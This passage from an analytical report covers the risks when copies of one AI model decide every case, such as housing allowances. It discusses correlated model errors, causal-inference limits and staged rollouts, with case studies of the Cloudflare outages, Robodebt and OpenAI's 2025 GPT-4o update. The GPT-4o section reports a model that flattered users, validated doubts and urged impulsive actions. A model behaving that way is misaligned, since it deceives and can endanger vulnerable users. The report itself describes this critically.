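They did compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there fitted the independence baseline. For example, among fictitious applicants with four applications, the baseline predicted that 33% would hear from nobody, and 29% did. This suggests that the excess at pymetrics comes from having one vendor, but the comparison can't show how much of it does, because the experiment's designers made the fictitious résumés about equally appealing, which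 removes one reason why real people are rejected repeatedly.

Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on all the models it could still run, which gave results for 939 people on 495 models. Every person was accepted by at least 52 models, so the vendor's models were far from interchangeable. But no one applies for that many kinds of job. When the researchers considered only jobs that attracted some of the same applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

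### Models from different vendors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, where random picks among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time, and 42% on Hugging Face, where random picks would agree 13% of the time.

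The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not the share of all questions on which both err. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and both are wrong on the same 10. If they give the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10, their agreement when both err is 60%, but they make the same mistake on only 6% of all questions.

The measure is also little help with a yes-or-no decision. If an agent can only stop an allowance or keep paying it, two models that both get a case wrong must have made the same mistake, so the figure is always 100%. The ministry needs to know how often both models get the same case wrong.

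On both leaderboards, models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing another brand doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

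*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether employers share a model. Each employer used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers all use one model, they interview the same people and the other 75% get no interview. When the employers used a random mix of models, about 20% got none. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Using different models from one company, or the newest model from each of several companies, left out only somewhat more people than the random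 mix. Using more than one model therefore mattered much more than which models were mixed. Some of the people left out may have been poor candidates, so the rejections were not necessarily all errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. A forecast's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

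The models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share misconceptions. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. They would share ignorance rather than a particular false belief. The high correlation may also partly reflect events that surprise almost everyone.

### Alike compared with what?

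Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this problem affects the whole subject. They point out that researchers must decide how much agreement to expect before they can say models agree too much, and that different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Garg also worked on the study of over 350 models.

Two models can be right or wrong together more often than their overall scores predict simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a quiz are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and neither influences the other. Each model is therefore right 60% of the time. A researcher who knows only this overall score would expect both models to be right or both to be wrong on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²). The actual figure is 82% for the easy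 questions and 58% for the hard ones, or 70% overall. The researcher could mistake the extra 18 points for evidence that the models are copies of each other.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But that doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues saw this when they analysed only OpenAI's models. The excess nearly vanished, then returned as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement, and concluded that they could not tell from their data which explanation is right.

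A claim may be wrongly refused because the case is hard or because the models share a quirk. The cause makes no difference to the claimant, but it matters a great deal to the ministry because it affects who could catch the error. If the case is hard for everybody, a second vendor's model or a human official would probably get it wrong too, but an official might notice an error caused by a shared quirk.

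Ballestero and colleagues used people as the comparison instead of a statistical baseline, but this also requires choosing which people. Their participants were all fluent English speakers in the United States, recruited online. A ministry would have to compare the copies with its own officials, whose shared training may already make them more alike than a random group of people.

### What copies have in common

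The third premise of the argument about copied agents was that copies of one model do not differ in the ways officials do. Copies can give different answers on the same file, especially when the decision is close, but given the same instructions they share the tendency behind those answers. The evidence is strongest for this kind of sameness. Good evidence also shows that different models, from one vendor or several, often make the same errors. It is much less clear how far this overlap exceeds what we would expect simply because some cases are hard for any model.

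The evidence is weakest for copies given different local guidance, which may be the arrangement governments use most. The closest evidence comes from the copies with human characteristics and the freight agents, neither of which handled real cases. This evidence suggests that different input makes copies less alike, but that small differences in a prompt won't recreate the variety of a human workforce.

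## What cannot be measured when one model decides every case

The ministry in the housing example wants to know what happens to tenants when it stops their allowance. When officials decided the cases, some claimants lost the allowance and others in much the same position kept it. Copies of one model share the same tendency, so they will mostly treat such claimants alike. The ministry may have better records than it ever had from 1,000 separate offices, but for many kinds of claimant every record will show the same decision.

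### The overlap condition

Let x stand for the recorded facts that influence the decision, such as the size of the mismatch, and let e(x) be the probability that a claimant of type x loses the allowance. Overlap means that, for every type,

0 < e(x) < 1

so claimants of each type have some chance of losing the allowance and some chance of keeping it.

Suppose the ministry wants to know how many claimants would fall into rent arrears if it stopped everyone's allowance. Let T be 1 for someone who lost the allowance and 0 for someone who kept it, and let Y be 1 for someone who fell into arrears and 0 for anyone else. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have after losing the allowance, whether or not they did lose it. Statisticians can estimate its average with a weighting formula:

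E[Y(1)] = E[T × Y ÷ e(X)]

Here E is the average over all claimants, and X is each claimant's type. Anyone who kept the allowance has T = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Dividing by e(X) makes up for their absence, so if one in five claimants of some type lost the allowance, each claimant who lost it counts five times. The formula also assumes that, among claimants of the same type, the choice of who lost the allowance had nothing to do with how they would have coped.

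In a made-up case, officials decide 2,000 claims, half with small mismatches and half with large ones:

| | Small mismatch | Large mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost the allowance | 200 | 800 |
| Lost it and fell into arrears | 60 | 320 |
| Weight, 1 ÷ e(x) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Estimated arrears if all had lost it | 300 | 400 |

The estimate is 700 people out of 2,000, or 35%. The plain rate among those who lost the allowance is 38%, which is too high because most of them had large mismatches.

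Now suppose a model takes over and never stops an allowance for a small mismatch. For those 1,000 claimants e(x) is 0, so there is nobody to weight more heavily and the formula would require dividing by zero. If they had all lost the allowance, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of them might have fallen into arrears, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Another million cases decided the same way would not narrow that range.

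If the model also stops every allowance with a large mismatch, e(x) is 1 for those claimants. The ministry can count how many fall into arrears, but it can't tell how many would have done so if their allowance had continued. It therefore doesn't know the effect of stopping the allowance for either group.

A probability close to 0 is nearly as bad. If the model stops 1% of allowances with small mismatches, ten people stand in for 1,000, and if one more of those ten is in arrears, the overall estimate rises by 5 percentage points. Analysts often drop such cases, which is called trimming. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) points out that trimming changes the question to one about only the people who remain. It also warns that the usual methods for calculating a margin of error tend to fail without any visible sign when few cases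 are comparable.

The ministry could instead extrapolate from similar cases. Suppose the model stops every allowance with a mismatch above €100, and 30% of claimants just above that line fall into arrears. If the arrears rate changes by at most 1 point for every €10 of mismatch, stopping the allowance of people with a €20 mismatch would put between 22% and 38% of them in arrears. But nobody can check the 1-point limit below the line, because nobody there lost the allowance. Ma and colleagues suggest raising the limit until the conclusion no longer holds, then judging whether outcomes could plausibly change that fast, given how fast they change where there is overlap.

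### Comparing with the past

If a ministry switches on all its copies of a model on the same morning, it still has its records from before, but every case after that date is subject to the model. To estimate the model's effect, the ministry has to extrapolate from the earlier records to the later period.

Suppose new arrears cases rise by 10 a month, from 200 in January to 310 in December, and the copies start work the next January. The old trend predicts 320 cases for that month, so if the ministry counts 400, it can attribute the extra 80 to the change. A monthly series is better than one figure from before the change and one from after, because it allows for the rise already under way.

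The 80 also includes the effects of anything else that began in January. Rents may have gone up. The ministry may have closed its telephone lines at the same time to save money, in which case it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of having nobody to call. The copies may also record arrears that busy officials never wrote down, which would raise the count even if no more tenants were in trouble. And if the ministry automated the work because of an unusually bad backlog, matters might have improved without the model.

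A jump within days of the switch is fairly convincing evidence that the switch caused it. Harm that builds up over two years is much harder to detect, because the old trend becomes a less reliable guide each month. The ministry can also look at tenants who receive no allowance. If their arrears also jump that January, the likely cause is higher rents. These tenants are an imperfect comparison group, because they probably have higher incomes and may respond differently to a rent increase. Without a comparison group, the ministry in the earlier example would have blamed its rule for 5 points of wrongful refusals when the rule caused 3.

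### Outcomes that a decision hides

With housing allowances, the ministry can at least observe arrears whichever decision it makes. In other fields, one of the two decisions prevents the outcome from occurring. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the person beforehand. This is the selective labels problem, which also affected the study of disability benefits.

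De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such records learns the risk only of defendants whom a judge thought safe enough to release. Its developers want it to estimate the risk of all defendants with a given file. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and the judge releases only the one whose employer comes to court to vouch for him. He does well, and the model learns that people with this file are safe, although the other man might not have been.

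*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that when a model and a human disagree, it may be possible to check the outcome in only one direction. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to automate decisions on small loans. He could look up whether a borrower repaid when the system rejected someone a loan officer had approved, but not when it approved someone the officer had rejected, because no loan had been made.

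### Testing a new rule on old decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a way to test an algorithm using disagreement between judges. The method, contraction, starts with the most lenient judge, whose decisions reveal the most outcomes. Like the comparison of disability examiners, it relies on the judges getting similar cases by chance.

Suppose a lenient judge receives 1,000 randomly assigned defendants and releases 900, of whom 180 fail, meaning they miss court or commit a new crime. A court wants to test a rule that would release 800 in every 1,000. Researchers rank the 900 by the rule's risk score and remove the 100 it ranks riskiest. If 45 of those 100 failed, 135 failures remain among the other 800. The researchers then compare this result with that of a stricter judge who released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, of whom 160 failed.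 The rule seems to produce 25 fewer failures while jailing the same number of people.

Now suppose a single decision-maker handles every case and releases 800 of every 1,000 people. Researchers can still test a rule that releases 700, by removing another 100 people from the released group. But a rule that releases 850 would free at least 50 people whose behaviour after release nobody has observed, so researchers cannot test any more lenient rule this way. This is true whether the decision-maker is one judge or a million copies of a model. The court could learn from its records that it releases too many people, but not that it jails too many. If developers rely on those records when they build each new version, they may make the system stricter over time without anyone intending it.

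Even with a lenient judge, contraction only approximates what the rule would do. It assumes that the 100 people the judge jailed would stay in jail, while the rule on its own might release some of them. Suppose the rule would release 40 of those 100 and 760 of the 900 the judge released, and that 120 of the 760 failed. Nobody knows how the 40 would have behaved, so the rule's true total is between 120 and 160 failures, which at worst equals the stricter judge's total.

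A second decision-maker can narrow such a range. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that applies when cases are randomly assigned to two groups of officials who work differently. In a made-up example, two loan officers each receive 1,000 similar applicants, and an AI system would approve 600 of each officer's applicants. The careful officer approved 420 of those 600, of whom 410 repaid and 10 defaulted. The generous officer approved 450 of the 600, of whom 350 repaid and 100 defaulted.

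The generous officer's records alone show that the system would have between 100 and 250 defaults, since 150 outcomes are missing. The careful officer's records show that at least 410 of such a group of 600 would repay, so at most 190 would default. Together, the two sets of records narrow the range to between 100 and 190. Neither officer ran an experiment, and both worked under rules that the AI system might replace. If the system replaces both officers, the next system's developers will have only one set of records.

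### When the experts all agree

Human officials don't provide overlap everywhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the cases officials find easiest to refuse never produce an outcome. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants there may learn nothing about them.

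As a remedy, the researchers propose trusting the experts where they agree. They tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. They could see whether authorities removed a child from home within two years only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. They first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, which were on record for every call. Where the model predicted less than a 5% chance of investigation, they recorded the child as not needing removal.

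This changed little with the real data, because few of the dismissed calls were that predictable. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed far more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, and a test that used only investigated cases did not reveal this failure. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a follow-up, presents the approach as an alternative to the strong assumptions that extrapolation usually requires.

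The remedy depends on experts being correct when they agree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave cases where experts share a misconception to later work. It would work poorly for copied agents. If 50 call workers who trained in different places all dismiss the same kind of call, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But 1,000 copies that dismiss it may all be repeating one mistake, and if developers recorded those decisions as true outcomes, they would train the next model to make the same mistake.

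### The errors of the system that went away

An agency may also be unable to tell whether it was right to switch. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) imagine that a more accurate algorithm replaces COMPAS, a program that US courts and parole boards use to predict reoffending. The new algorithm will sometimes recommend parole when COMPAS would have recommended against it. If the person released then commits a serious crime, reporters can run COMPAS on the old file and blame the new algorithm.

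When a new algorithm completely replaces COMPAS in parole decisions, it will sometimes keep someone in prison whom COMPAS would have released and who would then have committed a crime. No crime follows, so nobody investigates. People can therefore find the errors that the new algorithm introduces but not the ones it prevents. Lehner and Yeo suggest showing parole boards both recommendations instead. A board will sometimes follow COMPAS, and if the person it releases commits a crime, people can see the older system's error. But neither arrangement identifies the people who stayed in prison and would have harmed nobody.

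Their main concern is that agencies will abandon good systems, and they illustrate it with invented numbers for cancer screening. They assume an 80% chance that someone notices a cancer missed because of AI, and a 1% chance that someone notices one found because of it. Under their other assumptions, AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on an arbitrary scale, but blame lowers the clinic's total to 0.15, so the clinic would do better without a tool that helps its patients. They offer no data on how often this happens.

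When an AI system replaces people, the comparison is harder still. Engineers can run an old algorithm on a new case if they have kept it, but D'Amour notes that nobody can rerun a human decision, and that officials may have relied on impressions they never recorded. If its officials have left, the ministry can't even list the claims they would have decided differently.

### Cut-offs as natural experiments

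Narita and Yata (2021) are far more hopeful in *Algorithm is Experiment*. They argue that algorithms create many natural experiments, because an algorithm decides only on the inputs it receives. A judge may respond to a defendant's manner in court, which no database records and which may also predict reoffending. An analyst who has all of an algorithm's inputs can account for everything its decision was based on. Most algorithms also have a cutoff, so analysts can compare the outcomes of similar people on either side of it.

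To find those people, Narita and Yata define an approximate propensity score. If A(x) is the probability that the algorithm recommends treatment for a case x, then

p(x) = the average of A over all points within a distance δ of x, as δ shrinks to zero

Under a rule that stops the allowance when the mismatch exceeds €100, a claimant with a €300 mismatch has a score of 1, because every near neighbour loses the allowance. At €20 the score is 0. At exactly €100 it is 0.5, because half of the near neighbours lose the allowance. If the rule also requires that the claimant filed more than 30 days late, a claimant with a mismatch of exactly €100 who filed exactly 30 days late has a score of 0.25. Narita and Yata prove that the effect of the recommendation can be worked out from the records where this score is strictly between 0 and 1, but not for groups of cases where it is 0 or 1. The proof assumes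 that average outcomes don't jump at the line for some other reason.

Hardly any case falls exactly on a line, so analysts choose a small distance and generate many imaginary cases within that distance of each real one. They run the algorithm on the imaginary cases and average the results for each real case. They keep the real cases whose average is neither 0 nor 1, then compare treated and untreated ones with similar averages.

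Narita and Yata studied $10 billion of pandemic relief for US hospitals. A hospital qualified if it scored at least 20.2% on a measure of low-income patients, provided at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and had a profit margin of no more than 3%. In a plain comparison, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in hospital beds, as if the money had created room for them. The effect disappeared when they compared hospitals near the cut-offs, because the money had gone to hospitals that had more such patients anyway.

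So researchers could still correct a serious mistake even though the government applied the rule uniformly. But of the 4,633 hospitals in the data, only 485 had a usable score at one distance setting, and only 89 at a narrower one. The result applies to hospitals near the cutoff, and relief might have done more for a hospital close to bankruptcy.

Including cases farther from an algorithm's cutoff gives a larger sample, but the cases are less alike. Narita and Yata simulated a company that randomised treatment for 100 of 10,000 people and let an algorithm decide for the rest. Adding people near the cutoff raised the usable sample to about 1,275 and roughly halved the typical error. With the widest range around the cutoff, the sample exceeded 5,500 people, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 19% of the time.

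If the model treats any difference at all as a mismatch, the threshold is zero, and the ministry can compare tenants who are €1 out with tenants whose records agree. That could expose the rounding problem. The comparison would still be risky, because people whose records agree to the cent may mostly be employees with a single steady job. It also would not show what happens to tenants with a €3,000 mismatch.

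To use the method, the analyst must also be able to run the algorithm on imaginary cases. Narita and Yata therefore urge organisations to save every input and recommendation, even when an official overrules the recommendation. This analysis is harder with a language model. An analyst can change a mismatch in euros by a small amount, but it is unclear which letters count as only slightly different from a claimant's letter. The provider may also change the model before anyone does the analysis.

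### Randomness in a language model

Narita and Yata's framework also covers algorithms that decide partly by chance, as language models usually do. If a copy of the model stops a claimant's allowance with probability 0.73, either decision is possible, so overlap holds for that claimant even with no cut-off nearby. Two claimants with the same file may get different decisions by chance alone, as a researcher would want in an experiment.

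To use this, the ministry has to know the probability. It could run the same version of the model on the same saved file several hundred times and count how often it reaches each decision. It should use the file as it was before the agent began work, because some copies may telephone the claimant and others may not, and they will then decide on different information. Staff must also keep the first answer, because if they rerun the model whenever they dislike a decision, the draw no longer determines who loses the allowance.

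The draw must also affect the claimant only through the decision. A copy that stops a payment may also write a harsher letter or omit the right of appeal, and the comparison would then mix the effects of the letter with the effect of losing the money. Rounding differences that can change an answer at temperature zero are less useful than a deliberate draw, because the ministry would struggle to work out their probability afterwards.

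Where the model can reach different decisions on the same case, its randomness could provide good evidence. Suppose 10,000 tenants each have a 73% chance of losing the allowance. About 7,300 lose it and 2,700 keep it. If around 20% of each group fall into arrears, the ministry can estimate the difference in arrears rates between the groups to within about 2 percentage points.

Clear-cut cases are different. In the earlier formula the scores for "stop" and "call" were 1 apart. If they are 8 apart, the less likely option has a probability of

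1 ÷ (1 + e⁸) ≈ 0.03%

at a temperature of 1. Among 100,000 such cases, about 34 people would get the unusual decision. If 20% of them fell into arrears, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance falls to about one in nine million. An agent that reasons in writing makes many draws before it decides, so its real probabilities could be higher or lower, and only repeated runs would show them.

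The ministry could raise the temperature to 2, which would produce the unusual decision in about 1.8% of these cases. But it would then make about 1,800 decisions that its model rates as clearly wrong, and the higher temperature would make everything else the agent writes more erratic. If the ministry is willing to decide some claims at random, it would do better to choose the claims and the odds itself, as it would with a holdout group.

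Differences between human officials also reveal little about clear-cut cases. In the disability study, the outcome for 77% of applicants did not depend on the examiner. But examiners disagreed partly because they had different ideas of who qualifies, so comparing their decisions could expose one examiner's confident mistake. A model's draws vary only to the extent that the model is uncertain. If all the copies give a 99.97% probability to stopping the allowance over a €2 difference, about 3 in every 10,000 of those tenants will keep it by chance.

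## How much harm is done before an error is stopped

If the copies of a model in every office stop allowances over a €2 difference, they will keep doing so until someone notices and the ministry corrects them. A simple formula gives the number of people they harm in the meantime:

harm = cases per week × share harmed × (weeks to alarm + weeks from alarm to stop)

The alarm is the moment when the people in charge realise that something is wrong. They may then need weeks to find the cause, agree on a remedy and put it into effect, and the rule keeps harming people in the meantime. The formula assumes that the offices handle the same number of cases every week. If a ministry adds offices over time, it has to calculate the harm for each week and add up the results.

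### One fault, three ways to start

Suppose each of the 1,000 offices decides 100 cases a week, and a faulty rule harms 2% of the people concerned, or two per office per week. The alarm comes once the rule has harmed 200 people, and the ministry needs another eight weeks to stop it.

If every office starts on the same day, the rule harms 2,000 people a week. The alarm comes after a tenth of a week, which is half a working day:

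100,000 × 0.02 × (0.1 + 8) = 16,200

Now suppose the ministry starts with 10 offices and adds 10 more every week. The rule harms 20 people in the first week, 40 in the second, 60 in the third and 80 in the fourth. That makes 200, so the alarm comes at the end of week four. The ministry may keep adding offices for the next eight weeks, perhaps because nobody has yet traced the complaints to the rule. By week 12, 120 offices use it, and the total is

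20 + 40 + 60 + … + 240 = 1,560

The ministry could also start with 100 offices and add no others until it has seen the results. These offices harm 200 people a week, so the alarm comes after one week:

10,000 × 0.02 × (1 + 8) = 1,800

| How the ministry starts | Time to alarm | Harmed before the alarm | Harmed after the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 offices at once | Half a working day | 200 | 16,000 | 16,200 |
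| 10 more offices every week | 4 weeks | 200 | 1,360 | 1,560 |
| 100 offices only | 1 week | 200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |

With the simultaneous start, the alarm comes soonest, but the harm is still nine or ten times as great because so many people are exposed during the eight weeks it takes to stop the rule. Even an instant alarm would spare only 200 of the 16,200. Stopping the rule in one week instead of eight would cut the total to 2,200. A ministry that starts everywhere at once should therefore care more about stopping quickly than about a better warning system, at least for errors that people notice this quickly.

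A ministry that adds offices gradually can also limit the damage by adding no more when the alarm comes. The 40 offices already using the rule would still harm 640 more people over eight weeks, bringing the total to 840.

The example assumes that 200 harmed people always set off the alarm, which probably favours the simultaneous start. With 1,000 offices, 200 cases come to one for every five offices. Most officials have seen none, so nobody can see a pattern unless someone collects the complaints centrally. If the ministry instead adds 10 offices a week, each of the first 10 has seen eight cases by the end of week four.

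### What waiting costs

The ministry doesn't know in advance that the rule is faulty. Suppose the rule is good and helps 2% of people, for instance by paying an allowance that officials used to refuse by mistake. If the ministry holds back 900 offices for nine weeks, the people in those offices go without the improvement:

900 × 100 × 0.02 × 9 = 16,200 people

If the rule is faulty, starting with 100 offices spares 14,400 people (16,200 − 1,800). Let p be the chance that the rule is faulty, and suppose for now that harming one person is exactly as bad as failing to help one. The cautious start is worthwhile if

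p × 14,400 > (1 − p) × 16,200

which is true when p is above about 53%. So a ministry that thinks its rule has a 40% chance of being faulty should, on these numbers, start everywhere at once.

Few people would accept that advice, probably because they don't think the two outcomes are equally bad. A tenant who wrongly loses an allowance may also lose the flat, while one who gets an improvement nine weeks late may lose very little, especially if the ministry can backdate the payment. If one harm counts as much as ten benefits, the left side becomes p × 144,000 and the cautious start is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 10%.

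The threshold also depends on how long the ministry waits. It might need nine weeks if the harm is slow to appear, as rent arrears are. But in this example a faulty rule would set off the alarm after about a week, so two weeks without an alarm would be good evidence that the rule is sound. Holding back 900 offices for two weeks instead of nine reduces the number of people who miss the improvement from 16,200 to 3,600. The threshold then falls from 53% to 20%, or to about 2.4% if a harm counts ten times as much as a benefit.

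### Visible failures and hidden errors

These calculations treat harmed people as easy to count, but whether they are depends on the kind of error. People notice a visible failure, such as a crash, at once. A hidden error looks like a normal decision until someone checks its outcome or compares it with other decisions. If a fault makes the housing agent crash, offices will call the ministry the same morning, but if it makes the agent refuse 22 of every 100 claims instead of 20, it may be months before anyone notices.

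Suppose the ministry takes a year to notice the faulty rule and another eight weeks to stop it. Over those 60 weeks, the simultaneous start harms 120,000 people and the 100-office start harms 12,000. Adding 10 offices every week harms 36,600, because 600 offices are using the rule by the end. That is about three times as many as the 100-office start, although adding offices weekly harmed slightly fewer people when the error was noticed early. A ministry that keeps adding offices because it has heard no complaints is poorly protected against errors that people don't know to complain about.

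Assuming the same one-year delay for all three starts also understates the harm from the simultaneous start, because only the other two leave some offices on the old procedure for auditors to compare with offices on the new one.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's servers pass traffic between websites and their visitors and block attacks. The company can change a setting on all its servers worldwide within seconds. A bad setting therefore resembles a mistake shared by 1,000 copies of a model, except that its effects are usually easy to see.

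On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare showed visitors an error page. In its report on the outage, Cloudflare (2025) traced the problem to a file listing the traits a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The company's systems rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine. After a change to database permissions, the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries. The software that read the file normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

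The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them three minutes later, at 11:31. Engineers did not get most traffic flowing normally until 14:30, about three hours after that. Almost all the harm therefore came after the errors were detected, as in the example of the 1,000 offices.

Part of the delay came from a wrong diagnosis. Engineers were changing the database permissions gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it ran on a part they had changed and a good one when it ran elsewhere. The network failed, recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack to the engineers, and by coincidence the company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, went down as well. Although the database change was gradual, each new file reached the whole network, so there was no group of machines that stayed healthy while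 another failed, as there normally is during a gradual change.

The same incident included a hidden error. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version visibly crashed. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which marked them all as likely bots. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, and the websites' owners would have seen no crash.

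The faulty file was an input to a machine-learning model, but a database query and a size limit in ordinary software caused the outage. The case is therefore evidence more about automation than about AI.

Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 did not involve AI. Researchers had just disclosed a serious security hole in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that, to protect customers, its engineers began gradually increasing the amount of each incoming request that its software could inspect. During this change, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

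Switching off one part of Cloudflare's system triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed in the code for years. The change went out at 08:47 and took full effect within a minute. Automated alerts followed at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. For about 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who account for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. If the change had gone to 1% of the servers first and taken just as long to reverse, it would have affected roughly 0.28% of that traffic.

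The gradual change had worked as intended, because it revealed a problem while few servers were affected. The engineers then dealt with that problem through a system that did not introduce changes gradually. A ministry could easily do the same if it introduced a new model county by county, found that the model worded its letters badly, and corrected the instructions for all its copies in one afternoon.

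In November, a bug crashed the newer version of the software while the older one kept running. In December, a bug crashed only the older version, because the newer one was written in a language that prevents that type of bug. Neither bug crashed everything because the company was running both versions.

In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare promised to release settings gradually, as well as software. It explained that it had wanted near-instant changes because attackers change their methods quickly and customers stay exposed until a defence reaches them. As in the housing example, waiting can do harm. That harm can be great when a defence is urgent, but it was close to zero for switching off an internal testing tool. Cloudflare acknowledged in the plan that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

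The plan also describes how the outages hindered their own repair. Security controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. The November failure also disabled a check on the login page, so many customers could not log in to change their settings. If an agency relies on one model both to decide claims and to help staff investigate complaints, a single fault could likewise lengthen the time between noticing an error and stopping it.

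### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model that people used through ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Here the error was in an AI model's own behaviour, but the model was answering people's questions, not deciding claims or otherwise carrying out a policy.

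OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. After the release finished, OpenAI took about two days to notice the problem and about two more to stop it.

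OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short error could reach a very large number of them. But the share harmed is unknown. Many users will have received a gushing answer about a recipe and come to no harm, while someone in a mental health crisis may have had a dangerous conversation. OpenAI's accounts don't estimate how many people were in each position, so nobody can use the formula to calculate the total harm.

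OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users first, much as a ministry might start with 100 offices. The company compared how people used the two versions, which answers they preferred, and how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The results were good, but people often like flattery, so a test of whether users are pleased may count it as an improvement. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new signal in training the update, so it was checking the model partly with the same kind of evidence that had probably helped to make it flattering.

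OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early view was that the changes may have produced the flattery in combination.

Some expert testers who tried the model before its release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of them named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these vague doubts because the measurements looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and said that such doubts could block a future release, even when the measurements are good.

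A few attentive people noticed a hidden error that went unnoticed in a trial with many more users. The housing ministry could also miss an error if it judged its first 100 offices by how quickly they closed cases, because an agent that wrongly stops allowances without phoning anyone will close cases very quickly.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The scheme was automated but did not use AI, and its central calculation was simple division.

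Australian law based most of these payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. The scheme compared those figures with the income people had reported. If someone did not explain a difference, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the income evenly over the fortnights in the period. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the next six months while she receives benefits. The system spreads the money over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and the government sends her a bill.

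Officials already had evidence that this would go wrong. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but this kind of comparison exposes hidden errors, and the department could make it because staff were still calculating debts by hand. That same year a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law.

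*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces long extracts from the official inquiry's report, describes a pilot and a manual version of the scheme in 2015. Only about 40% of the people the department contacted got in touch. Some of the others had moved house, and some didn't understand what the department wanted. Since the scheme averaged the income of people who didn't reply, the department could have expected the automated system to do this to most people.

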